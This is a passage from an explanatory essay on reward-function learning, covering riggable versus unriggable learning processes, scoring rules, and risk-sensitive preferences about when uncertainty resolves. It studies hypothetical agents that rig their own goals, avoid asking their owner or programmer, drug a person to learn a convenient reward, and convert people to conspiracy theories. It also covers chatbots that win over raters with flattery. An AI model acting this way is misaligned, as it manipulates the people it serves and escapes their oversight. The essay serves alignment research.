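| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever goal is right. The child asks the mother anyway, because 9 is more than 1.

A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggested a more vivid case. An AI can ask someone whether they want to try heroin, or it can give them the drug unasked. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, they say no, and it learns one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking scores 2 more under both reward functions, but the AI gives them the heroin because giving earns 5 under the function it would then learn, while asking earns 1 under the other.

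The words "with certainty" matter because a sensible policy can score badly on average under every candidate goal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the robot can either do nothing, which scores 0 under both goals, or phone its owner and do the job she names, which scores 1 under the right goal and −2 under the other. Judged by T alone, phoning is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and the same is true for C. But the robot that phones always scores 1 under the right goal.

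Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows its optimal policy. Suppose policy A beats policy B under every candidate goal, whatever happens. For each candidate, choose a dividing score above anything B can get and below anything A can get. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected mixture of goals, and so to the same average dividing score. A's value is above that average and B's is below it, so B can't be optimal.

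A qualified converse holds for riggable processes. A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces the reward functions that the process returns but keeps its structure, so any mixture of the old functions becomes the same mixture of the new ones. The proof builds an example much like the table above. At some point in any riggable process, two actions lead to different expected goals. The relabelled functions all give 1 more reward for one action, but the agent takes the other because it leads to a goal that gives more reward overall.

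A riggable agent might waste no reward under the goals it actually has if the payoffs happen to be benign, but the structure of its learning process doesn't prevent waste if the payoffs change.

The remaining theorem is that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly defined over a larger set of environments. The two processes assign the same probabilities to the agent's observations and the same averaged reward function e(h) to every complete history. The agent's score depends only on these probabilities and reward functions, so its best policy is the same under both processes.

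### Why the equivalence doesn't make the coin harmless

It would be easy to take this last theorem as reassurance. If a robot that flips a coin behaves exactly like one that learns facts about the world, perhaps the flip is a kind of learning after all. But the facts in question turn out to be strange ones. For the two independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues give an uninfluenceable equivalent in which the goals, with B for the banking reward function and D for the medical one, are:

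| What the parents would say | Goal in the equivalent process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × B − 0.5 × D |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × D − 0.5 × B |
| One of each | 0.5 × B + 0.5 × D |

A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and last goals in the table is B, which matches what the original process returns, as the theorem requires. But if the parents disagree, the goal is an even mixture whichever parent the child asked, so the mother's answer alone no longer sets the goal.

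The same construction works for the owner and the coin. In the invented eight-hour day, the robot flips the coin and spends all eight hours on the task the coin selects. If the owner would have chosen that task too, the equivalent process gives the robot 1.5 × 8 = 12. If she would have chosen the other, it gives 0.5 × 8 = 4. The average is 8, the same as the robot's score under the original process. The equivalence preserves this average score but has no bearing on the value of the robot's work to the owner, which averages 4.

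The parents example has a simpler equivalent. Suppose a sealed letter names the right career, and whichever parent the child asks will read it aloud. A child who can ask only once hears the same answers with the same probabilities as before. Asking the father is harmless here, because the letter is the standard and both parents report it faithfully. Real parents with separate opinions have no such letter, but the child could not tell the two cases apart from anything it observes.

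*Uninfluenceable learning agents* used a stricter notion of equivalence between environments, called counterfactual equivalence. Under this definition, a learning process that accepts either a human's answer or a coin flip is influenceable, because no counterfactually equivalent environment turns it into learning about the starting state of the world.

A goal set by a coin flip also fits what *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls an uninformed reward function, one that carries no information about either the environment or the true reward. The paper's example is a reward model that uses a randomly initialised neural network with no training on human feedback. An agent using such a model would still optimise, and can be completely certain of its goal, even though that goal is essentially arbitrary.

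### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the parent example on a 4-by-3 grid under several priors. The robot starts next to the father and two squares from the mother, with the money and the stethoscope each one step away. Until it asks someone, its learning process gives each career a probability of one half.

The robot learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. It tracked its position and which of three beliefs it held (banker, doctor or undecided), making 36 states. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. They judged both agents by her answer.

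| What the robot believes about the parents | Standard agent, own count | Standard agent, mother's standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" (riggable) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" (riggable) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds (unriggable) | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Certain to agree, even odds (uninfluenceable) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

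In the first set-up, both agents can predict that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent walks to the mother first and then back to the money, because its learning process counts her answer only if she gives it. The detour takes four extra turns and lowers its reward by 0.4 under either reward function, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

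In the second set-up, the standard agent asks neither parent, because both would tell it to become a doctor, and that goal can earn it at most 1. Without asking, its goal stays half banking and half medicine, so it takes the money and counts its reward as 4.9. By the mother's standard, the money is worth nothing and the agent has lost 0.1 by moving. The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

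With independent parents, the robot does worse by asking the father than by not asking at all. If it goes straight for the money, it scores 9.9 by the mother's standard when she favours banking and −0.1 when she doesn't, an average of 4.9. Asking the father halves that average, because his advice sends the robot to the stethoscope half the time, and on half of those occasions the mother would have wanted the money. (This comparison is calculated from the experiment's reward figures.)

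These problems are small enough that the best policies can be worked out by hand. The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the pointless question, the refusal and the convenient parent without anyone programming them in. It doesn't measure how often larger systems would do the same.

### When the person can change

An uninfluenceable learning process can still be a bad one. *Reward function learning* points out that a process which never learns anything is uninfluenceable. So is "ask the infant", if the infant's answer is already fixed, and so is "learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite". A process that always returns "make the owner smile" is also uninfluenceable, but it would give an agent a strong reason to drug the owner to make her smile.

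In the comments on that post, its author argued that when an AI asks people about their preferences, the AI learns about them, they learn about themselves, and they form new preferences. He saw no clean way to separate these effects, and thought the last was essential because human preferences are so incomplete. A commenter replied that a designer could enforce a separation by training a value model only on labelled examples. The AI could then ask the most informative questions, and it would have no reason to ask leading ones, since an answer it can already predict carries little information.

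One objection is that this holds only if the AI asks because it needs information. If the design treats the answer as permission, the AI benefits from a predictable "yes". This distinction seems to be the crux. A doctor who asks a patient to consent to surgery is rightly asking for permission, and may try to persuade the patient. A designer who uses people's answers as permission has to decide which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, and neither unriggability nor uninfluenceability settles that.

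The parent example avoids this difficulty because the mother's opinion never changes. Carroll and colleagues instead let the AI's actions change the person's reward function. In their example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now would want it never to do so, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by both standards. They also found that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks desirable, so we may not be able to tell from the formal structure alone which version of the person should count. They compared eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences, and each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

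*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also assumes that an AI system will shape people's preferences and beliefs. The system estimates a person's true well-being from behaviour, feedback and language, and tries to improve it. Higher-level preferences, or meta-preferences, restrict which policies it may use, and are meant to prevent it from manipulating people or locking in their preferences. These constraints apply to the system's conduct, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' conditions apply to how an agent learns its goal. The system may therefore still gain from changing someone's mind, but some ways of doing so are ruled out.

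## Does it matter which version of the goal scores the agent's actions?

An agent that learns while it acts gets a new estimate of its goal after every step. Suppose a robot cooks at ten o'clock and finds out at noon that it should have been washing up. It could score the cooking by the estimate it held at ten or by what it knows at noon. It could also leave the cooking out of the score because it is in the past. The designer has to pick a rule, and the choice affects whether the robot hurries to settle its goal, avoids learning it, or keeps switching goals.

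### Four scoring rules

So far, a reward function has given each complete history a single number. To compare the rules, we have to split that number up by step. Let R₁ be the reward that R gives for the first step, and so on up to Rₘ for the last. Let P₁(R) be the probability that the learning process gives to R after the first step, and so on up to Pₘ(R) at the end. The agent has now reached step n. It looks for the plan with the highest expected score, and the score can take any of these forms, where each Σ adds up over the candidate reward functions:

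| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Final goal: the goal learned by the end scores everything | Σ Pₘ(R) × (R₁ + … + Rₘ) |
| Present estimate: today's estimate scores everything | Σ Pₙ(R) × (R₁ + … + Rₘ) |
| Future only: the final goal scores only the steps still to come | Σ Pₘ(R) × (Rₙ₊₁ + … + Rₘ) |
| Moment by moment: each step is scored by the estimate held at that step | Σ P₁(R) × R₁ + … + Σ Pₘ(R) × Rₘ |

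Armstrong and colleagues use the final-goal rule, and the household robot's scores in the earlier sections followed it too.

An agent is consistent over time if it keeps to its plan as long as events go as it expected. The two inconsistent rules are present estimate and future only. Their formulas contain n, the present step, so the function that the agent maximises changes as n advances, and the agent at step 5 may reject a plan it made at step 1.

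The other two rules give each complete history a single fixed number. Dewey, in *value loading*, wrote the final-goal rule as a weighted sum over possible goals, and a commenter replied that the sum is just one complicated utility function. An agent that maximises one fixed function has no reason to drop a plan unless it learns something new. The function can still be a bad one, though, and Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the combined function alone whether the learning process behind it is riggable.

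### The robot with two levers

The pizza robot starts in the middle of a small grid. Two pizzas are one step north, a splash of mud is one step south, the washing lever is one step west and the cooking lever is two steps east. Cooking both pizzas gives a reward of 1 under the cooking goal, and washing the mud gives 0.5 under the washing goal. Each turn subtracts 0.05 from the reward under both goals, except the last, when the robot walks into a wall and switches off. Until the robot pulls a lever, its learning process assigns each goal a probability of one half.

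Under final-goal scoring, the robot cooks the pizzas, walks to the cooking lever, pulls it and switches off, which scores 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. *Reward function learning* compares this with cooking and then switching off at once. The shorter plan scores 0.95 under the cooking goal and −0.05 under the washing goal, while the robot's plan scores 0.8 and −0.2. The robot chooses the plan that is worse under both goals because the shorter plan would leave its goal an even mixture of the two, and so would score only 0.45, the average of 0.95 and −0.05.

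Scoring past work by a later goal also makes the robot harder to train. Q-learning credits an action with its reward when the action happens, and the pizzas are worth only 0.5 when the robot cooks them. A training method can't credit them with their final value of 1 until the run ends. Armstrong and colleagues could use Q-learning for the robot with two parents because the money or the stethoscope came on the last step, when the estimate was already final.

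Scoring only future rewards doesn't affect an ordinary agent's choices, because its past rewards stay the same whatever it does next. But it can change the robot's choices, because the value of the pizzas it has already cooked still depends on which lever it pulls later.

At the start nothing is in the past, so the future-only robot makes the same plan, worth 0.8. Once it has cooked and stepped back to the middle, pulling the cooking lever would improve only the score of something it has already done, so it abandons the plan. It can now gain most by washing the mud and pulling the washing lever, which is worth 0.35 in either order. If it washes first, the washing is then in the past too, so the robot skips the lever and switches off. Its goal is still an even mixture, and the whole run scores 0.6 by the final-goal rule. If it pulls the lever first, washing becomes its final goal, the pizzas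 add nothing to the score, and the run scores 0.25.

A robot that foresees all this can do a little better. It washes the mud first, then pulls the cooking lever, and cooks the pizzas last, for a final score of 0.65. The washing earns nothing, because the final goal is cooking, but it removes a temptation. If the robot left the mud alone, pulled the cooking lever and cooked, its score at that point would be 0.75. It could then collect another 0.3 of future reward by switching its goal to washing, so it wouldn't stop there. (The 0.75 and the 0.3 follow from the robot's reward figures.)

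Economists use a similar analysis for people who give too much weight to the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats such a person's decisions as a game between her selves at different times, in which a "sophisticated" self correctly predicts what later selves will do. The robot that washes the mud first is sophisticated in this sense. Its conflict, however, comes from giving too little weight to the past.

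With present-estimate scoring, the robot scores every plan by its present even mixture, including plans that would change the mixture, so walking to a lever only wastes turns. It cooks, washes and switches off, which scores 0.6.

The inconsistency appears when the robot can't work without changing its estimate. Suppose the cooking lever is in the pizza room and the washing lever is in the mud room, so that entering either room sets the goal. The robot again plans to do both jobs for a score of 0.6. But its goal becomes cooking as soon as it enters the pizza room, so it no longer has a reason to wash and switches off after cooking. The run scores 0.45 under the mixture it started with and 0.95 under its new goal.

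Moment-by-moment scoring produces the strangest behaviour. With the levers back in their original places, the robot pulls the cooking lever, goes back and cooks the pizzas for a reward of 1, then pulls the washing lever and washes the mud for 0.5. The nine turns subtract 0.45, leaving a total of 1.05. The robot could not score that much under any single goal, since the most it can earn is 0.95 under cooking and 0.45 under washing. This whole run would score only 0.55 under the cooking goal and 0.05 under the washing goal. The robot is consistent over time, in that it carries out its plan to the end, but it is hard to describe it as learning anything.

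### Cake or death

In most of the lever examples, the agent is too keen to set its goal. The "cake or death" puzzles, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, show the opposite problem. An agent thinks its goal is equally likely to be baking people cakes or killing them. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 under the goal that favours it. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which goal is right, without penalty, and the answer removes all doubt.

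In *Cake, or death!*, the agent first scores its plans by its current estimate. If it asks, half the time it hears "cake" and bakes one cake, which it currently values at 0.5. The other half of the time it hears "death" and causes three deaths, which it currently values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for 1.5. The agent prefers not to ask, because an answer of "cake" would make it do something it currently values less.

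Armstrong traces this error to one term in the formula. The designer has used the probability that a goal is correct given the evidence so far and the planned action, but needs the probability given the whole course of events. Given only the evidence and the plan to ask, cake has a 50% chance of being the correct goal, whatever the programmer says later. Given the whole course of events, the chance is 100% if the programmer says "cake" and zero if the programmer says "death".

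Correcting the term gives final-goal scoring. One cake after the answer "cake" is worth 1, and three deaths after "death" are worth 3, so asking is now worth 2 and the agent asks. This is 0.5 more than not asking is worth, and that difference is the gain from settling. The formula for two exclusive tasks, min(0.5 × 1, 0.5 × 3), also gives 0.5.

If the learning process also accepted a coin flip, flipping would be worth 2 as well. So the repair that makes the agent willing to ask its programmer would also make it willing to flip a coin.

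*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about scoring. It studies agents that can rewrite their own utility functions, such as a chess program that finds a bug and gives itself a function that always returns 1. It finds this ability harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting and scores the future by its current function. This makes sense for an agent that already has the right goal, since any change would make the goal worse. But an agent that is still learning its goal needs some changes, and the same rule makes it resist them.

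Final-goal scoring can also lead an agent to avoid asking a question when it can predict the answer. Suppose the agent has worked out that its programmer would say "cake", but the learning process counts the answer only once the agent has heard it. If the agent asks, it makes one cake and scores 1. If it doesn't ask, the two goals remain equally likely, and causing three deaths scores 1.5. Armstrong compares the agent's position to plausible deniability. The simulated robot that avoided both parents because they would say "doctor" had learned to avoid asking in the same way. If cake were the easier goal, with three cakes available or one death, asking would score 3 and not asking 1.5, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 points to hear an answer it already expects.

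One reader of *Cake, or death!* objected that an agent which knows the programmer will say "cake" must also know that it is in the world where cake is right. The reply was that an agent that doesn't ask is in a third world, where nobody has said anything. The reader was using "world" to mean a description of what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies, including the answer to a question it never asks. In the post, a world contains only what actually happens. The problem seems to go away on the reader's definition, because the right goal can depend on the answer the programmer would have given. Requiring the agent's expected goal to be the same whatever it does also removes this incentive to stay ignorant.

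### A true sentence that lowers the score

In 2014, Armstrong gave an earlier version, with different numbers, of his example of an agent that would rather not learn that the hard task is the right one. The agent gets one attempt at producing either a cake or a death. The easy task always succeeds, and the hard one succeeds one time in ten. The agent doesn't know which task is easy or which is right, and it considers all four combinations equally likely. If it picks a task at random, it succeeds 55% of the time. Either product is worth 0.5 under its mixed goal, so its expected score is 0.275.

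Then the agent overhears someone it trusts say that the right task is the hard one. Its estimate of its goal hasn't changed, but the most it can now hope for is 0.1, because even if it learned everything else, it would be attempting a hard task. Armstrong concluded that the agent would much rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker than heard this.

Commenters thought that a proper Bayesian wouldn't mind bad news about an action's value. One gave a version of the example without morality, in which an agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, and a trusted person reveals that it is worth 0.1. The agent's expectation falls from 0.55 to 0.1, but it gains nothing by silencing the person, since the action would still be worth 0.1. Another commenter asked why anyone should reject news because it is bad.

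Armstrong agreed that a standard Bayesian agent would not reject bad news. But he replied that an agent still loading its values doesn't follow one fixed utility function, and that its expectations need not balance for mixed statements unless the designer builds that in. He gave the example of a cookie that his mother would say is wrong to take if he asked her. If taking it becomes wrong only when she says so, he can avoid doing wrong by taking it without asking.

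Whether Armstrong or the commenters are right depends on whether the goal is already fixed before anyone tells the agent what it is. If one of the four combinations is true whether or not anyone mentions it, an agent that blocks its ears still faces a hard task, and its score of 0.275 was too optimistic. If the goal stays an even mixture until somebody speaks, the agent really does score 0.275. The example seems to favour the commenters, since each of its four worlds has a definite right answer. The cookie example describes a different learning process, in which being told settles the goal, and there Armstrong's worry holds.

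### When the person changes

Carroll and colleagues face the same choice of scoring rule for people whose preferences change. Their "real-time reward" scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment, "final reward" scores everything by what the person wants at the end, and "initial reward" scores everything by what the person wanted at the start. Initial reward resembles present-estimate scoring, but the designer freezes the estimate, which makes the rule consistent over time.

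In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, Bob values the first exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he values each further exposure at 100. Under real-time reward, the AI loses 100 at first and gains 100 at every later step, so the total from converting him is positive in any run of more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for permanent changes of this kind. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, making the change will earn more total real-time reward in any sufficiently long run.

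Final reward gives the AI a reason to convert Bob even in a run of one step, because the converted Bob judges his own conversion. Initial reward protects him from conversion if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer and later loses his belief, the AI will work to restore it.

Freezing the estimate doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave a person's preferences alone, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike being one. An AI that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would later rate each step as a poet at −10.

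Carroll and colleagues think common training methods already resemble these objectives. In their view, training recommender systems to maximise long-term engagement resembles optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They think the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after they have read it. A chatbot can then score well by winning its raters over, for example with flattery.

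### Scoring a coin flip

In the invented example of the household robot's eight-hour day, flipping the coin scores 8 and waiting for the owner scores 7.5 under final-goal scoring, moment-by-moment scoring, and future-only scoring applied at the start of the day. All three rules therefore favour early settlement.

Present-estimate scoring gives both plans 4. It values an hour of either task at 0.5, based on the robot's even odds in the morning, whatever the robot hears later. The robot therefore has no reason to flip the coin, but also none to wait for its owner. If it can also scrub the kitchen, worth 0.6 an hour, it will want to scrub all day for a score of 4.8. Scrubbing for an hour and then following her instructions would score only 4.1, so the robot has a reason to avoid her.

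The other three rules rank the robot's plans in the same order here because a fair coin leaves the learning process unriggable. *Reward function learning* proves that if the process's current probabilities always equal their expected later values, the final-goal and moment-by-moment scores differ only by an amount that the agent's future actions can't change. Suppose the robot cooks the pizzas before it asks its owner which goal is right. Moment-by-moment scoring gives it 0.5 for certain. Final-goal scoring gives it 1 or 0, depending on her answer, which also averages 0.5. Past rewards don't affect the ranking either, because the robot can't change their expected value, so a future-only robot has no reason to break its own plans.

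An unriggable process also rules out endless switching between goals. Once the process gives a goal probability 1, the expected later probability of that goal must also be 1, which is possible only if the probability stays at 1. Switching repeatedly after becoming certain therefore requires a riggable process, such as the one with the two levers. Moment-by-moment scoring makes a series of switches worthwhile from the start. Future-only scoring can lead a robot to make the same switches one at a time, without planning the series.

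With a riggable process, the scoring rule also affects when the robot should settle its goal. Under the final-goal rule, the robot can do the work first and pull the lever afterwards. Under the future-only and moment-by-moment rules, it gains from a lever only if it pulls it before the work, so these two rules give the robot more reason to settle its goal early.

The fair coin keeps its advantage under every rule except present-estimate scoring. That rule removes the advantage by making the owner's answer useless to the robot too. The robot gains from an early answer only because it can act on the answer. Armstrong points out that an agent has no extra desire to know its values if it scores by its final goal and can't expect to shift that goal, whatever the facts are. If such an agent couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care whether it learned its values.

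## Can an agent prefer early answers that it cannot use?

Suppose the household robot has to spend the next two hours on its charger. Its owner will wait either one hour or two before telling it whether to tidy or cook, so it will know before it can start work either way. There is no planning pressure, because the robot can't use the extra hour of knowledge. If it maximises expected reward, it is indifferent between the two times.

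The way some agents value the future makes an early answer worth more or less to them than a late one, even when no action depends on it. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes Towards the Timing of the Resolution*, illustrate this intrinsic timing preference with a PhD student about to leave for a month's paid holiday in France. The examiners have graded his exams, and he can learn the result before he goes or when he comes back. Some people would want to know at once and others would rather wait, and Chew and Epstein regard both attitudes as rational.

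A machine with the first attitude might have a reason to settle its goal early even if its designer gave it useful work to do while it waited.

### Putting a date on uncertainty

An ordinary lottery specifies outcomes and their probabilities, and a temporal lottery also specifies when the uncertainty resolves. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, compare two temporal lotteries that pay 5 in the first period, then 10 or 0 at even odds in the second. In one, the agent learns the second payoff in the first period. In the other, it learns this only in the second period. Both have the same payoffs and probabilities, so a rule based only on these can't rank one above the other. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents who distinguish the two, and showed that no single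 utility function over the payoffs can represent such choices.

Their alternative is a recursive utility, which computes today's value from today's reward and a summary of tomorrow's uncertain value:

v = u(c, E[v′]).

Here c is today's reward, v′ is tomorrow's value, and E takes the average. The agent combines the two using the function u, which rises with both.

Suppose tomorrow's prospects have an expected value of either x or y, with equal probability. If the agent learns today which it faces, its value is ½u(c, x) + ½u(c, y). If it learns tomorrow, its value is u(c, ½x + ½y). On a graph of u against its second argument, the early value is the midpoint of the chord between the points at x and y, and the late value is the height of the curve midway between x and y. So the agent prefers early resolution in every such case exactly when u is convex in its second argument, and late resolution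 when u is concave.

The same chord and curve explained why a robot gains from knowing its goal before it acts. In that case the curve sagged below the chord because the robot could choose among policies, but here it sags because of the formula the agent uses to value the future, so it would sag even if the agent had no choices.

Ordinary discounted reward has u(c, m) = c + γm, which is linear in m, so an agent that maximises expected discounted reward is indifferent to when it learns something it can't use.

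### A risk-averse robot on its charger

Designers sometimes want an agent to avoid gambles, even at some cost in average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning aims at this, and one natural way to write such an agent's value is

V = r − (g/k) log E exp(−kV′).

Here r is the reward for this step, g is the discount factor (γ in the previous formula), and k is the degree of risk aversion. The expression −(1/k) log E exp(−kV′) is a certainty equivalent, the sure value that the agent ranks equal to the gamble. As k approaches zero, this expression approaches the plain average. Economists call preferences of this form multiplier preferences and credit them to Hansen and Sargent. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) treats risk-sensitive preferences as one of several alternatives to discounted expected reward.

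In an invented example, the robot will receive either 10 or 0, with equal probability, two steps from now, and nothing before then. Let g be 0.9 and k be 1.

If the robot learns the outcome after one step, it will then hold something worth 9 or 0. The value now of that prospect is −0.9 × log(½e⁻⁹ + ½), which is 0.624.

If the robot learns the answer only after two steps, then after one step it still faces the gamble between 10 and 0, which is worth −0.9 × log(½e⁻¹⁰ + ½), or 0.624, at that point. Nothing uncertain happens before then, so discounting this value once more gives 0.561 at the start.

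Early resolution is therefore worth about 0.06 more, although the robot gets the same reward with the same probability on the same date. (An agent that maximised expected discounted reward would value both at 4.05. The figures here are so much lower because a k of 1 is severe for stakes of this size. With k at 0.1, they would be 3.17 and 3.08.)

The difference comes from the order in which the robot discounts and adjusts for risk. With early resolution, it discounts the prize first and then penalises a gamble between 9 and 0. With late resolution, it penalises a gamble between 10 and 0 and then discounts the result. It applies the same k to both, so the larger gamble gets the heavier penalty. When g equals 1 there is no discounting, and both come to 0.693.

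This holds for any uncertain prize X. With Y = exp(−kX), early resolution is at least as good as late resolution whenever E[Y^g] ≤ (E[Y])^g, which is always true because raising a number to a power g between 0 and 1 is concave. For a normally distributed prize with variance σ², the advantage of early resolution is exactly ½kg²(1 − g)σ². The advantage is zero if the agent is risk-neutral, doesn't discount, or faces no variation in the prize. If k is negative, the agent likes risk and prefers late resolution.

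A designer can also make an agent risk-averse by applying one utility function to its total return, such as −exp(−k × total discounted reward). In the example, the total is 8.1 or 0, and the certainty equivalent is 0.693 no matter when the robot learns which it will get. This agent has no timing preference because it scores each whole history and then averages the scores. But its attitude to risk changes over time. By the tenth step, discounting has shrunk its remaining rewards to about 35% of their size, so it treats a gamble then as an agent with a k of 0.35 would. The recursive agent has a timing preference because it keeps k at 1 throughout.

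### Unequal goals, not unknown goals

The recursion depends on how much the robot's future value varies. Uncertainty about the goal adds to this variation only if the robot can attain more value under one goal than under the other.

Suppose that the robot can earn a in total if tidying (T) is right, and b if cooking (C) is right. It hears the answer after one or two steps on the charger, and then collects the reward straight away. The table uses even odds and the same g and k. It also gives the gain from settling (here half the smaller reward). (All the figures are invented or follow from the two formulas.)

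| Attainable under T and C | Gain from settling | Value if it hears early | Value if it hears late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.5 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 8 and 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 0.624 | 0.561 |

The robot is equally unsure of its goal in every row. The gain from settling is largest in the first row, but there the robot has no intrinsic reason to hear the answer sooner, because it will end up with 5 whatever the answer is. In the last row, the robot has nothing to gain from cooking, so knowing its goal wouldn't change what it does, but it still prefers an early answer. The two sources of pressure can therefore move in opposite directions.

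Chew and Epstein make a similar point by changing their example. The student has now finished his degree and is waiting to hear from two schools that he likes equally. An offer arrives before his holiday, but he doesn't know which school sent it. They think people would more often be indifferent to finding out early which school it was. They therefore propose an axiom that an agent should not care about timing when the possible prospects are equally good.

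For a machine, "equally good" depends on how the designer scaled the candidate reward functions. If T is the robot's only goal and the robot is neutral to risk, doubling every number in T doesn't change how T ranks plans. But if T and C started out equal, doubling T gives a risk-averse robot a reason to want an early answer, even though the housework and the owner haven't changed.

### A coin, a phone call or no answer

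How the robot responds to a timing preference depends on its learning process. For the example in the last row of the table, we first assume that the robot is certain to get an answer eventually.

If only the owner's answer counts, as in an uninfluenceable learning process about a choice she has already made, flipping a coin doesn't change the robot's uncertainty. The robot would phone her instead, and would give up as much as 0.06 of immediate reward to hear her answer one step sooner. If she hasn't decided yet, the robot has nothing to find out, but it would gain by pressing her to decide sooner.

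If the learning process accepts a coin flip as final, the robot can settle its uncertainty early whenever it chooses. Flipping early enough to know the answer after one step is worth 0.624, while waiting for the owner is worth 0.561, so the robot flips. An ordinary robot on a charger had no reason to do this. If the robot could deliberately set its goal to T, doing so would be worth 8.1.

But the robot may be able to avoid getting an answer at all. Many of the designs discussed earlier treat an unsettled goal as an average of the candidates. Under the average of T and C, the robot can tidy for a guaranteed reward of 5, worth 4.05 now, which it scores far higher than hearing from the owner or flipping a coin. An unriggable learning process doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the average goal but not the spread around it. So a risk-averse robot with very unequal goals would try above all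 to avoid learning the answer, and would want an early answer only if it couldn't avoid one.

With the equal goals in the first row, never learning would be worth only about 2.03, because the robot would count only half the value of whichever task it did. It would want an answer but wouldn't mind when it came.

The robot prefers not to learn its goal because it averages the possible goals before adjusting for risk. A designer could instead have it treat an unsettled goal as a gamble that resolves at the end of the run. Avoiding the owner would then only delay the bad news, and the robot would again prefer to learn its goal early.

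### What would an early answer be worth?

Economists have estimated the strength of this preference with a version of recursive utility that Epstein and Zin introduced in 1989. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, write it as

U_t^ρ = (1 − β)c_t^ρ + β[E(U_{t+1}^α)]^(ρ/α).

Here c_t is consumption at time t, U_t is the value of consumption from then on, and β is the discount factor. The other two parameters describe different attitudes:

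- Relative risk aversion, 1 − α, measures how much the agent dislikes gambling with a given proportion of its wealth.
- The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily the agent moves consumption from one date to another when the terms of the exchange change. An agent with a low elasticity wants steady consumption.

The agent prefers early resolution exactly when its relative risk aversion exceeds the inverse of its elasticity. If the two are equal, the formula reduces to ordinary discounted utility, and the agent doesn't care when the uncertainty is resolved. Models of financial markets often use a risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of 1.5. Since 10 is far more than 1/1.5, these values imply a strong preference for early answers, whether or not the people using the models want one.

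Epstein and colleagues asked what share of all present and future consumption such an agent would give up to have every risk resolved next month, if it couldn't use the information. They estimated roughly 25–30% in a well-known model with long-lasting shocks to growth. Individual results ranged from 20% to 31%, depending on the risk aversion, the elasticity and whether volatility varies. They thought it implausible that anyone would give up so much for information they couldn't use.

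The price depends heavily on how long changes in growth or risk last. When growth in one period doesn't help predict growth in the next, the price falls to about 7–10% for the same range of risk aversion. In a model of rare economic disasters, it is 42% if changes in the risk of disaster persist and 22% if the risk is constant.

Those percentages describe consumers in particular economies, so they can't be carried over to a robot. But persistence does seem relevant, because a goal affects the reward for every later step. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2019), in *Recursive utility and parameter uncertainty*, study a close analogue, an agent whose consumption depends on a fixed number that it doesn't know. They derive an exact expression for Epstein–Zin utility as the discount factor approaches 1, meaning that the agent becomes very patient. In that limit, relative risk aversion determines the agent's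 attitude to the unknown number, and the agent still dislikes not knowing it under the usual assumption about how risk aversion relates to smoothing over time.

*Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium* (Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer, 2012) explains why learning about a fixed quantity has such large effects. The agent's average estimate is a martingale, like the expected goal in an unriggable process, so each revision permanently changes what the agent expects. These permanent shocks matter especially to an agent that prefers early resolution.

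A preference for early information can conflict with a preference for spreading risk. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) compares one coin that decides all future consumption (always 1 or always 0) with a fresh coin in every period. The single coin gives more information early, but the separate coins spread the risk. Stanca proves that spreading the risk matters more under Epstein–Zin preferences of the usual kind. The risk-sensitive robot also prefers the separate coins. For two periods of 1 or 0, starting one step from now, it values the single coin at 0.50 and the separate coins at 0.65 (with g at 0.9 and k at 1). If one goal yields more reward than the other, settling the goal for the whole run is equivalent to tossing the single coin. Such a robot might want its goal settled early, but it would prefer a new draw each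 hour to one draw for the day.

### Do people have this preference?

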